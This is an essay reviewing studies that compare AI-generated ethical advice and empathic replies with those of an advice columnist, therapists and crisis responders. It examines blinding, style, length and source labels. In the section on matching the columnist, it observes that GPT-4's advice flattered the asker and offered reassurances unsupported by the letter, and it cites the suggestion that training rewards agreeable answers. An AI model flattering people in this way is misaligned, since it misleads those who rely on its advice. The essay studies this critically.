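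The student and GPT-4 both wrote that the armed robbery was wrong. The student's reason was that the man had hurt an innocent, hard-working person to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote about the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy, and about a cycle of addiction and harm. Since the verdicts were the same, raters who preferred GPT-4's answer must have had other reasons. They may have found its explanation more complete or its vocabulary more educated. GPT-4's lead was largest in the ratings of intelligence, which is consistent with either reason.

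### Whether style produced the preference

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in *Scientific Reports*, which had published the original study, attributes the result to style. Aharoni and colleagues had already acknowledged this possibility. They noted that style and content are hard to separate even in principle, because people use a writer's choice of words to infer meaning and judge the quality of the reasoning. They suggested that future researchers match the answers' length more closely or replace the text with illustrations.

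Another way to test the idea is to change an AI's style and see whether raters still prefer its answers. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, did this with two older OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from the models and from 30 people. Groups of about 77 raters then said whether they agreed with each answer's verdict and with its justification, and whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

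Raters agreed more with the humans in scenarios with no moral stakes and more with the AI in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to make them shorter and add typing errors like those in the human answers. A new group of raters read the rewritten answers to the difficult dilemmas and agreed with the AI and the humans about equally.

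This is weak evidence that style matters, because davinci-002's original lead in those dilemmas was not statistically significant and left the rewriting little to remove. Davinci-003 had a clear lead, but the researchers did not rewrite its answers. In the original answers, length, typing errors and the use of "I" strongly affected raters' guesses about the source but had no detectable effect on their agreement with the answers.

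Raters may have sided with davinci-003 because it rejected acts such as pushing someone off a bridge, not because it wrote better than people did. In the difficult dilemmas, its answers were less favorable to sacrificing one person for several than the human participants' answers were. Raters also tended to disagree with justifications that used words such as "lives" and "save", and to agree with those that used "murder". Aharoni and colleagues' raters had less opportunity to choose by verdict, at least for acts like the robbery that hardly anyone defends.

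Garcia and colleagues also found that raters agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not an AI had written them. The researchers interpret this as a bias against AI, but raters could also have disliked an answer first and then decided that an AI had written it.

### GPT-4o and the columnist

A few sentences from a student are a low standard for ethical advice, even if they are the best of 68 attempts. Dillion and colleagues started with a similar comparison, in which 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5 and by other participants. GPT-3.5 had a small advantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the harder test that followed, in which 900 people rated advice by either Appiah or GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column.

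Raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. If raters had marked GPT-4o's advice up on everything because they liked it more, its rating for nuance should have been higher too. Nuance is also a large part of what a reader might want from a philosopher, since many people who write to the column already know the obvious considerations and can't decide between them.

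Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advice used more positive and more moral language than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, this could explain some but not all of the difference in ratings. Positive language is mostly style, but moral language can also be part of the substance. For example, telling someone that they owe their spouse honesty uses moral language, but it may also be the main point of the advice.

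Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o's training data extended into the period from which some of the dilemmas came. The data may therefore have included Appiah's published answers to some of the questions. If so, GPT-4o's advice could have combined his judgment with a more appealing presentation.

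### Matching the columnist's length and format

Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published between May and August 2023, with a version of GPT-4 that had not changed since March. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an early account of the same experiment, describes how they prepared the advice.

The researchers told GPT-4 that it was an ethicist answering readers' questions in the first person. As a sample, they gave it one of Appiah's replies, about a couple who planned to leave money only to children whose marriages met their religious standards. They then adjusted the instructions, without assessing the quality of the advice, until GPT-4's answers resembled Appiah's in length and paragraphing. For the study, they generated only one answer to each dilemma. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343, so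 the AI had no advantage in length.

One of the dilemmas came from a man who had been married for ten years to a doctor who worked long hours. His spouse believed he was a consultant, when he actually lived on a trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month. His family advised him to keep the secret, but it was becoming hard to bear. GPT-4 answered that trust is the foundation of a relationship and that the secret had kept his spouse from making informed decisions about their life together. It expressed sympathy for his possible wish to be loved for himself, praised his move towards honesty and encouraged him to tell the truth.

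The raters were 69 business students at the Wharton School, 17 experts in ethics, and 100 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. None of them knew who had written the answers. The experts were academics and clergy, mostly from outside the United States, so they were less likely to have read the column. Some raters saw one answer at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and chose the more useful one.

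| Raters | Usefulness of Appiah's advice | Usefulness of GPT-4's advice | Number of choices | Preference rate for GPT-4 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 5.05 | 5.06 | 517 | 59.6% | 53% to 67% |
| Business students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 263 | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 110 | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |
| All | | | 890 | 57% | 50% to 64% |

The intervals come from converting the published regression results into preference rates. These results allow for the fact that each person made several choices.

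The usefulness scores were almost identical in every group. Across all raters, the data rule out an average lead for Appiah of more than about a quarter of a point. Raters chose GPT-4's answers more often overall, but the preference was barely statistically significant and came mostly from the laypeople. Choices can reveal a small preference that separate scores miss, because some people score everything higher than others do, and this variation disappears when the same person compares both answers.

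The experts' 55.5% preference rate for GPT-4 is very uncertain because only 11 experts made choices. The interval includes a true rate of 34%, at which experts would choose Appiah about twice as often as GPT-4, and also a rate of 75%. Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts find the AI's advice as valuable as the columnist's, but a safer conclusion is that the panel was too small to show a preference either way. Still, experts who found GPT-4's advice foolish would have chosen it much less often than these did.

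Almost all the experts said they found it hard to guess which answers came from an AI. Some experts and students suspected that an AI had written part of the advice, perhaps because the final survey asked how often they used ChatGPT.

### When readers know who wrote the advice

Meincke and colleagues then tested whether people would accept ethical advice from an AI if they knew its source. They randomly assigned 642 people from Prolific to three groups and gave each person five of the earlier dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. The other two groups saw both answers to each dilemma and chose the more useful one, with true source labels in one group and no labels in the other.

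| What participants saw | Preferred the human | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with source labels | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without labels | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues predicted that people would become more willing to take an AI's advice once they saw how good it was. The fall from 72.6% to 53.2% is consistent with this, but the wording of the question also changed. A person can find ChatGPT's answer more useful and still prefer to discuss a family secret with a human. The researchers acknowledge that the new wording may account for part of the fall, so the experiment can't show how much came from reading the advice.

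The comparison between the two groups that read the advice is cleaner, because only the labels differed. Removing the labels raised the share choosing the AI by 6.9 percentage points. With labels, Appiah's advice scored 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's for usefulness on the 7-point scale. Without them, GPT-4's scored 0.11 points higher, but the difference was not significant. As with the physicians' forum replies, people thought less of the same text when they knew a chatbot had written it.

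The group without labels also repeated the earlier blinded comparison with new people from the same website. They preferred GPT-4's version of the column 53.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for laypeople in the first experiment. A programming error had removed the planned attention checks, so careless answers may have pulled the new figure towards 50%. The earlier figure came from only 50 people, so chance could have raised it. Laypeople probably do slightly prefer GPT-4's version, but the larger experiment gives little reason to think they choose it as often as 60% of the time.

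In four of the 20 dilemmas, participants who read the advice were less likely to prefer the AI than participants who saw only the question. These dilemmas concerned people who reserve beach spots and leave, a reward for returning a stolen bike, paying to enter a site linked to the Confederacy, and using ChatGPT for a university department's paperwork. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these dilemmas were less emotional than the others, and that Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do while GPT-4 had stayed abstract. They noticed this after seeing the results, so these differences are only a possible explanation. Similarly, in the forum exchange about a lingering cough, two of three raters preferred the physician who made a specific suggestion.

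### What matching the style can establish

The answers were matched in length and format, so greater length, the simplest explanation for a preference, can't account for the result. GPT-4 did at least as well as Appiah with slightly fewer words and similar paragraphs, whereas ChatGPT wrote far more than the physicians on the medical forum.

Meincke and colleagues overstate their case when they say that keeping the style consistent allowed a comparison of quality alone. An AI answer of 323 words in four paragraphs can still be more flattering than a philosopher's. GPT-4's advice about the trust fund contains several flattering phrases, including one that applauds the man's honesty. Terwiesch and Meincke suggested that GPT-4's high ratings might come directly from training that rewards agreeable answers and discourages controversial ones, and proposed repeating the test with a model without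 this training. Later in their paper, Meincke and colleagues accept that participants judged the advice and its delivery together.

The researchers also had no group that read GPT-4's advice in its ordinary style, so they can't say whether imitating Appiah made the advice more appealing, less appealing or neither. Dillion and colleagues' results can't fill this gap, because their study used a different model, more dilemmas and different questions about quality.

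The sample reply may have taught GPT-4 some of Appiah's ways of reasoning as well as features of his style, such as the length of his paragraphs. In it, Appiah reports what a scholar of Judaism told him about inheritance, separates what religious law permits from what is wise or decent, and asks whether threatening to withhold an inheritance amounts to coercion. GPT-4's training data probably also included earlier columns. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch said that GPT-4 had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah" by looking over his shoulder.

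The experiment shows that GPT-4 could write new columns that readers found about as useful as the real ones. That matters to someone who wants advice and has no philosopher to ask. The experiment is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had good moral judgment of its own, because a skilled imitator can borrow the columnist's conclusions and habits. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might write more useful columns or show better judgment.

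GPT-4 did about as well against Appiah, a professional philosopher, as against undergraduates, with preference rates of roughly 54% to 60% in both cases. If raters were good at recognizing moral insight, Appiah would probably have been much harder to match. But the tasks were different. GPT-4 had more room to show its abilities in a full column than in 600 characters, and explaining why armed robbery is wrong offers little opportunity for insight.

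### Approval by well-informed judges

Ethical advice has no answer key, so it is unclear what its raters could be wrong about. On one view, good ethical advice is simply advice approved by people who are well placed to judge it.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed a similar standard for art in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He held that the standard is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense, notice fine details, have long practice, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. Applied to ethical advice, this standard would make the best answer the one that similarly qualified judges prefer.

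A blinded comparison provides some of these conditions. Hiding the source removes one kind of prejudice, and showing both answers lets raters compare them. The comparison doesn't give raters practice or an eye for detail, so on this view the choices of 11 experts could matter more than those of hundreds of laypeople. The experts' interval of 34% to 75% would then be the study's most important result, but it is too wide to show whether experts prefer the AI's answers.

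A larger panel might still not agree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give advice on medical ethics from one ethicist's judgments. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and ethical frameworks. Hume accepted that good critics may disagree without either being at fault, because of temperament or the customs of their country. If ethics is similar, a preference rate near 50% might mean either that the answers are equally good or that each suits a different kind of judge.

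Researchers could tell these apart by having many experts judge the same dilemma and checking whether those with similar moral views make the same choices. Meincke and colleagues had only five or six expert choices per dilemma. Averages also hide this kind of disagreement. Terwiesch and Meincke note that their method penalizes controversial advice, although a reader might learn more from two opposed answers, one excellent and one useless, than from a safe answer that everyone scores at 5.

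The standard also depends on who counts as qualified. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) observes that claims that AI can improve people morally assume that moral expertise is possible. An academic who has read a lot of moral philosophy may reason more carefully than a layperson about a dying parent or an unfaithful husband, but won't necessarily give better advice.

### Advice that is persuasive and wrong

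Others hold that advice can win everyone's approval and still be wrong. In 1850 many respected Americans would have approved of advice to return an escaped slave to the owner. Defenders of the approval standard can reply that those judges were prejudiced and therefore unqualified. But to recognize the prejudice, one already has to know that the judges gave some people's interests too little weight. That moral judgment is needed to decide which judges qualify, so basing it on the approval of qualified judges would be circular.

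Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, made a more practical objection to these studies. He told Scientific American that a rater who reads quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time, and that it was wrong to treat the average judgment of casual raters as more reliable than Appiah's. The response times give his objection some support. The typical layperson who compared pairs of answers finished ten dilemmas and a short survey in about 29 minutes. With a question of about 175 words, like the one about the trust fund, each dilemma required about 840 words of reading. At that length, a rater would have had to read almost 290 words a minute to finish in that time, even without stopping to think. The experts took about a third longer.

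Marcus's objection doesn't show that Appiah's advice was better. A columnist can think for a long time and still reach a poor conclusion, and experts who read more slowly did not clearly prefer his advice either. But if advice can be wrong, researchers need evidence of its quality that doesn't depend on how much people like it.

Advice often rests on claims about the situation, which a careful reader can check against the question. GPT-4 told the man with the trust fund that his spouse might have chosen to work less if they had known about the safety net. But he wrote in his letter that he had repeatedly assured his spouse that his income was secure, so they did not need to work. GPT-4 did not mention this, though its argument still has some force because a trust fund is safer than a consultant's job. GPT-4 also assured him that his spouse's love did not depend on his wealth. Nothing in the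 letter shows this, and the spouse already knew that he had plenty of money. These sentences are kind and fluent, and a rater with under three minutes could easily accept them.

Another check is consistency, since an adviser who has good reasons for a verdict should not change it when irrelevant wording changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' choices in moral dilemmas changed with details as small as whether the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". A reader who sees only one answer can't notice this. The models chose between set options rather than writing a column, and a fair comparison would also measure how consistent human advisers are. The study still shows that a model can defend a verdict well without having a stable reason for it.

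Researchers could also ask philosophers with different outlooks to list, before seeing any advice, the considerations that a good answer must address. They could then score each answer against the list, much as HealthBench scores medical advice against criteria written by physicians. The scores would show whether an appealing answer left out someone the decision affects, though not which verdict is right. Either Appiah or the AI might score higher. The AI may well miss fewer considerations than one columnist does, because it was trained on millions of moral arguments.

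### Advice that helps the asker understand

Alison Hills, an Oxford philosopher who has written about moral testimony, argues that a person who follows correct advice without seeing why it is correct lacks something important. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so may have a true belief, but they can't explain it or apply the reasons to a new case. If the purpose of ethical advice is understanding, the better answer is the one that better prepares the asker to reason about the problem.

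*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes between deferring to an adviser and weighing the adviser's reasons. Deferring is sensible when a physicist says matter has more than four phases, since few people could check. When a friend points out that a mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat ride to work, the listener can see that the friend is right without having to trust them. Many philosophers think people should treat moral advice more like the remark about the bike, because deferring stunts their moral growth or leaves them with views that are not really their own.

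Landes and colleagues gave people advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others, and measured whether they changed their answers after reading it. In one experiment, participants read AI-written advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human philosopher. They trusted the philosopher more, but the advice persuaded them equally under both labels. In another, participants first used a chatbot that gave either sensible or irrelevant answers. Its moral advice then persuaded them equally in both cases.

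The researchers then gave each participant a recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons did, although absurd ones may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if so, defer to it. *Justification optional* similarly reports that participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether the researchers attributed it to a chatbot or to a moral adviser. The paper suggests that advice may simply offer people an easy way out of a dilemma.

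A more favorable interpretation is that people usually already know the main reasons on both sides of an everyday dilemma. A bare recommendation to help a stranger may remind them why helping matters, and they may then change their minds for good reasons that the recommendation didn't state. A better test would use dilemmas in which most people miss the important consideration.

If people tend to defer, their preferences are poor evidence about understanding. For example, in the four dilemmas where Appiah gained ground, readers apparently liked being told plainly what to do, and a plain instruction is easy to follow without thinking. GPT-4's more abstract answers might have made them think harder, or might only have been vague. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) describes the view that AI advisers should help people question their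 assumptions instead of giving verdicts. An AI that did this well could lose a blinded comparison to one that just answered the question.

Some ethicists care mainly about whether people act well, rather than whether they understand why, and see nothing wrong with deferring to an adviser who is right more often. In one of the column's dilemmas, a volunteer asked whether to tell a 100-year-old woman that she would soon lose her home. It matters more to the woman that the volunteer does the right thing than that the volunteer can explain it.

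To measure understanding, researchers would have to test readers after they read the advice. They could ask the man with the trust fund to explain the strongest reason against his decision, or ask whether he would decide differently if his spouse were about to retire. They could ask again a month later. Terwiesch and Meincke would have liked to ask the column's letter writers how useful the advice was, but the letter writers were anonymous. The raters had to imagine being the asker instead, and did not have to live with the decision.

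## AI and trained responders offering emotional support

Someone who writes about a death in the family or a failing marriage may want comfort more than advice. A reply that makes them feel understood has already helped, so perceived quality is a better guide to a reply's value here than in medicine, where a patient can like a wrong answer. In most studies, however, the raters are third parties judging how compassionate a reply to someone else seems.

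### GPT-4 against laypeople and crisis responders

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people in Canada and the United States. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy experiences and five of painful ones, and collected replies from people and from GPT-4.

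For the first two experiments, ten people from the research website Prolific replied to every account. Seven graduate students and research assistants ranked the writers by compassion, and the researchers kept the replies of the top five. For the other two experiments, the researchers used all the replies from five volunteers at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, who had trained to answer crisis calls by telephone.

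The researchers gave GPT-4 one account at a time and asked for an appropriate empathetic response. They generated five replies to each account and used them all rather than picking the best. Raters saw each account with one human and one AI reply. They scored how well each reply reflected the writer's feelings, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was, and the researchers combined these scores into a compassion rating from 1 to 5. Raters also chose the reply that better addressed the experience.

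| Experiment | Human writers | Source labels | Raters | GPT-4's lead in compassion | Preference rate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected laypeople | Hidden | 54 | 0.58 | Above 50% |
| 2 | Selected laypeople | Hidden | 98 | 0.65 | 68% |
| 2 | Selected laypeople | Shown | 99 | 0.27 | 57% |
| 3 | Crisis responders | Hidden | 126 | 0.83 | 74% |
| 3 | Crisis responders | Shown | 121 | 0.38 | 62% |
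| 4 | Crisis responders | Shown | 58 | 0.50 | Above 50% |

Every lead in the table is statistically significant. The 74% preference rate against crisis responders corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 1.05, somewhat smaller than the 1.30 on the medical forum. Labeling responses with their true source cut GPT-4's lead in compassion by more than half but did not remove it.

In a separate comparison, raters found the selected laypeople's replies no less compassionate than the volunteer crisis responders' and preferred neither group's. This doesn't show that crisis training is useless, because the researchers had selected the laypeople for the same quality that raters later scored, and the responders had trained for live calls. Half of the accounts also described happy events, which people don't usually call a crisis line about.

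GPT-4's lead was larger for painful experiences than for happy ones in all four experiments. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that people associate compassion with suffering, and that people with good news may care more about hearing from someone close to them.

In the fourth experiment, raters also scored how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. GPT-4's lead was widest for caring, at 3.24 against 2.69, and the three scores together statistically explained part of its lead in compassion. That explanation is of limited value because the caring items asked about things such as expressing empathy and offering comfort, and a rater who found a reply compassionate would probably score it highly on those too.

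### Therapists who knew they were competing

Volunteers may not do their best work when they reply to a stranger's invented account. Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, told 13 mental health professionals that they would compete with ChatGPT, which gave them more reason to try. Most were clinical psychologists, and nine had a background in couple therapy. Each had a month to reply to nine short scenes from couple therapy. They worked in two groups, and each group voted for the other's best reply to each scene.

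The research team likewise picked the best of ChatGPT's replies to each of the 18 scenes. The team had told ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4, to optimize the "common factors" of therapy. These are qualities, such as empathy, cultural competence and a good working relationship with the client, that may explain why different kinds of therapy have similar results.

For each scene, 830 American adults each saw one randomly chosen reply. They scored it from 1 to 7 on five statements based on the common factors, for example that the reply was caring and that a good therapist would say it. ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.72 out of 35, and the therapists' replies averaged 26.12.

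Hatch and colleagues call this a large difference and report an effect size of 1.63, which seems misleading. A lead of 1.6 points over five statements is about a third of a point on each 7-point scale. In a later model in the paper, ratings have a standard deviation of about 3 points, which would make the effect size about 0.5. Still, ChatGPT at least matched therapists who had time and motivation, and whose colleagues picked out their best replies, so low effort is a less convincing explanation here than on the medical forum.

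ChatGPT's instructions also described in detail most of the qualities that raters later scored. The therapists knew the comparison would cover the common factors, but they may not have followed a checklist as closely as a chatbot does. Part of ChatGPT's lead may therefore come from following instructions well.

Clinicians seem to rate AI replies less favorably than laypeople do. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate replies written for internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The clinicians rated the AI's replies about as good as the therapists'. Some called the AI's replies polished but generic, too empathetic at times and not challenging enough. The blinding was imperfect, since the raters correctly identified 79% of the human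 replies and 63% of the AI's.

### Length and wording

ChatGPT's replies to the couples were 91% longer than the therapists' and more positive in tone. After adjusting for length, Hatch and colleagues still found 31% more nouns and 40% more adjectives in ChatGPT's replies, but similar numbers of verbs, adverbs and pronouns. They suggest that ChatGPT put the couples' problems in context better, since nouns name people and things and adjectives describe them. But ChatGPT might just have written in a denser, more formal style, and counting adjectives doesn't distinguish a well-observed detail from a stock phrase about a "safe, supportive space".

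To check the human ratings, the researchers used software to estimate the empathy and connection expressed in each of the 36 replies. ChatGPT's replies scored 0.75 standard deviations higher than the human replies on empathy and 1.00 higher on connection. After adjustment for length and types of word, the differences fell to 0.25 and 0.83, and neither was statistically reliable. With so few replies, the adjusted empathy result is compatible with a substantial lead for either side. Because the analysis used the software's estimates, it doesn't show how much length affected the 830 people's ratings.

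In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), a small study from the University of Cambridge, thirty raters scored replies to nine scenarios, such as telling a patient that the hospital needs another blood sample because it lost the first. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, and health professionals averaged 2.6. Longer replies scored higher, and length accounted for about 48% of the variation in the replies' average scores.

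This doesn't mean length caused 48% of the variation. The AI replies were usually longer and always scored higher, so any other trait they shared, such as apologizing more, could have produced the same correlation. Comparing long and short replies from the same source would be a better test.

The professionals also spent very little time on their replies, finishing all nine in 8 to 15 minutes, or about 50 to 100 seconds each. The lowest-rated reply came from a professional who told the patient that the blood had clotted and ended with "Sorry about that." The highest-rated was Claude's answer to a patient tired of waiting in an emergency department. It apologized, offered a blanket, water or snacks, and promised to keep the patient personally updated. Unlike Claude, a nurse would have to find the blanket, and one who knows how busy the department gets might hesitate to promise it.

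### Onlookers, recipients and single replies

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026), Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton questions claims that AI is more empathetic than people when they rest on onlookers' ratings of replies to short passages. Onlookers can tell whether a reply sounds kind, but the person in distress knows better whether it comforts them. Thornton compares an AI's reply to the average of many people's guesses at an animal's weight, which is usually closer to the true weight than most of the individual guesses. Training on huge amounts of human writing similarly averages out the clumsy remarks that individuals make. Onlookers may rate a reply higher for having none, while the person who wrote in might forgive a clumsy remark from somebody who noticed what was particular about their situation.

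Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, came closer to measuring how recipients judge replies. In three studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They chose to hear from a human or an AI, received a reply from that source, and rated it. In a fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. The researchers then obtained replies to up to two of these situations, at most one from a stranger on Prolific and one from GPT-4o, depending on the participant's choices.

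| Study | Human writers | Chose a human | AI's lead in empathy (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, imagined situations | Undergraduate assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2, imagined situations | Undergraduate assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3, imagined situations | Selected laypeople and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4, participants' own situations | Strangers on Prolific | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The figure of 0.89 is for a combined rating that also covers feeling comforted, cared for and validated. The others are for empathy alone.

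People still rated the AI's replies higher when the replies were about their own lives, which is evidence that onlookers' ratings are not simply wrong. But the AI's lead in those ratings was small, and it was smallest in the third study, which used replies collected by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. The undergraduates who wrote the human replies for the first two studies seem to have been a weak comparison group.

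These ratings are hard to compare with those from a blinded comparison because participants chose the source of their replies. In the fourth study, people received an AI reply only about a situation for which they had wanted one. They may have chosen a human for the situations that are hardest to answer well. Anyone who always chose the same source could not contribute to the comparison between sources.

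All of these studies also end after one reply. A crisis responder has to find out what has happened, whether the caller is safe and what kind of help they want, and does much of this by asking questions and listening to the answers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues gave credit for a reply that asked for more detail, but nobody answered the question, so raters could not see how the writer would have used the answer. On the telephone, a responder can also use tone of voice and silence.

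Psychiatric News (2025) describes a comparison of whole therapy sessions in which a human therapist did better than ChatGPT-3.5. Reviewers more often faulted ChatGPT for asking too few questions or failing to follow up. Among reviewers, 36% thought the human understood the patient's inner reality, and 19% thought ChatGPT did. Some said ChatGPT's empathy felt generic, while 7% thought the human followed the agenda too rigidly and missed chances to address the patient's needs. ChatGPT-3.5 is a very old model. A newer one may ask better questions, but a comparison of single replies would hardly show the improvement.

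### What a source label changes

The raters in the couples study guessed after each reply whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written it. They were right only slightly more often than chance, but their guesses went with large differences in their ratings:

| | Rater believed a therapist wrote it | Rater believed ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| Therapist's reply | 28.80 | 22.74 |

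Raters scored replies 4.5 to 6 points lower when they believed ChatGPT had written them, a much larger difference than the one between ChatGPT's replies and the therapists'. Hatch and colleagues suspect a fear of technology. But as in the moral Turing test by Garcia and colleagues, raters may have disliked a reply first and then guessed that ChatGPT wrote it. Researchers have to assign the labels at random to measure the effect of the belief itself.

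Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, reviewed the research on source labels and empathy (23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*). People rate AI text as more empathic than human text, but they rate text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. Many also prefer empathy from a human, even if they rated the AI's empathy higher or have to wait for the human.

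*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on labels, nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, and only the label varied. (A different team with similar names put true and false labels on replies from the medical forum.) *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* repeats the procedure of the first study, in which participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply that they believed either an AI or another participant was writing. Every participant then received an AI-written reply about their experience.

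Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. They also felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The result held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models. Some participants suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI, and they rated the reply lower. As with the guesses in the couples study, they may have become suspicious because they didn't like the reply.

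Because an AI wrote every response in these studies, they can't show whether its better wording outweighs the negative effect of an AI label. In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, it did. Labels lowered the rate at which raters preferred GPT-4's responses by 11 or 12 percentage points, but the rate stayed above 50%. The drop for advice in the style of the ethics columnist was 7 points. Labels may matter more to people receiving support than to onlookers. In an earlier experiment that Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, people received replies about their own situations. Overall, AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but when the replies were accurately labeled, they felt equally heard by both.

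People's choices favor humans more clearly than their ratings do. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants in research by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply instead of getting a chatbot's immediately. Participants in studies by Wenger and colleagues showed a mild preference, choosing humans 57% to 62% of the time. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter chose the AI most of the time. Some participants may have alternated out of curiosity, especially in a task with 16 or 20 choices, which would pull the share of human choices towards 50%.

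### Prejudice, or a value beyond the words

One interpretation is that labels expose a prejudice against AI. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, the replies were all written in the same way, but participants who thought they came from a machine gave them lower scores. Ong and colleagues point to a general mistrust of machines, and Wenger and colleagues note that people also resist AI advice on subjects that have little to do with empathy. Some evidence suggests that good experiences with AI reduce this resistance, as one would expect if it came from unfamiliarity.

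On this view, blinding removes an error, and the 74% preference rate is a better measure of GPT-4's replies than the 62%.

The other interpretation is that people have good reason to care about what the label tells them. A friend who spends an hour listening shows by that effort that the person matters to them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong adds that empathy builds a relationship one can turn to later. A chatbot's reply may contain the same words without being evidence of either. If so, blinding hides part of what makes a reply valuable, and the 62% is closer to the truth.

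Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered most for replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, which favors this second view. A human who writes "my heart aches for you" may be telling the truth, but most people assume that an AI is not. A summary of the person's problem can be just as accurate from either source. A general dislike of AI should have lowered ratings of both kinds of reply about equally. However, people may have a more specific prejudice that machines are good at analysis and bad at feelings, which would produce the same pattern.

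In all four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than the humans', although they knew which were which. They may have answered as if a person had written the AI's text, or judged effort by how full and careful a reply looked. Perceived effort predicted higher ratings for both sources, and in two of the studies the link was clearly stronger for human replies. People seem to value effort from a human, but they don't see much of it in an ordinary stranger's reply. The AI did not reliably beat the better human replies on authenticity or on how connected participants felt to the writer.

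The two interpretations predict different things about people who have used AI for support for years. If the penalty is a prejudice, it should fade as they find the replies help. If people instead value something only a person can give, they should keep choosing humans for some purposes even after they stop doubting the AI's competence. Most existing studies are too short to test this.

Suspicion of AI can also hurt human writers. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Anat Perry, a co-author of the label studies, warns that messages may stop seeming sincere as people come to assume that AI wrote all of them. In the couples study, therapists' replies got their lowest ratings from people who mistook them for ChatGPT's.

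### Symptoms and skill in treatment

In treatment, whether the person gets better matters more than whether a reply seems empathic. Heinz and colleagues tested a therapy chatbot on adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that symptoms fell more among people who used the chatbot than among people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that the chatbot was better than waiting, but it doesn't show how the chatbot compares with a therapist.

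A Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), compared AI with therapists on one part of treatment, written feedback on homework. It randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups. Five groups followed a nine-week CBT program based on a self-help book, and the sixth was put on a waiting list. Four of the five received weekly feedback, either from an AI or from one of 13 therapists. The researchers told half of these people the truth about who was writing and deliberately misled the rest. A psychologist checked the AI's feedback before sending it but never needed to change it.

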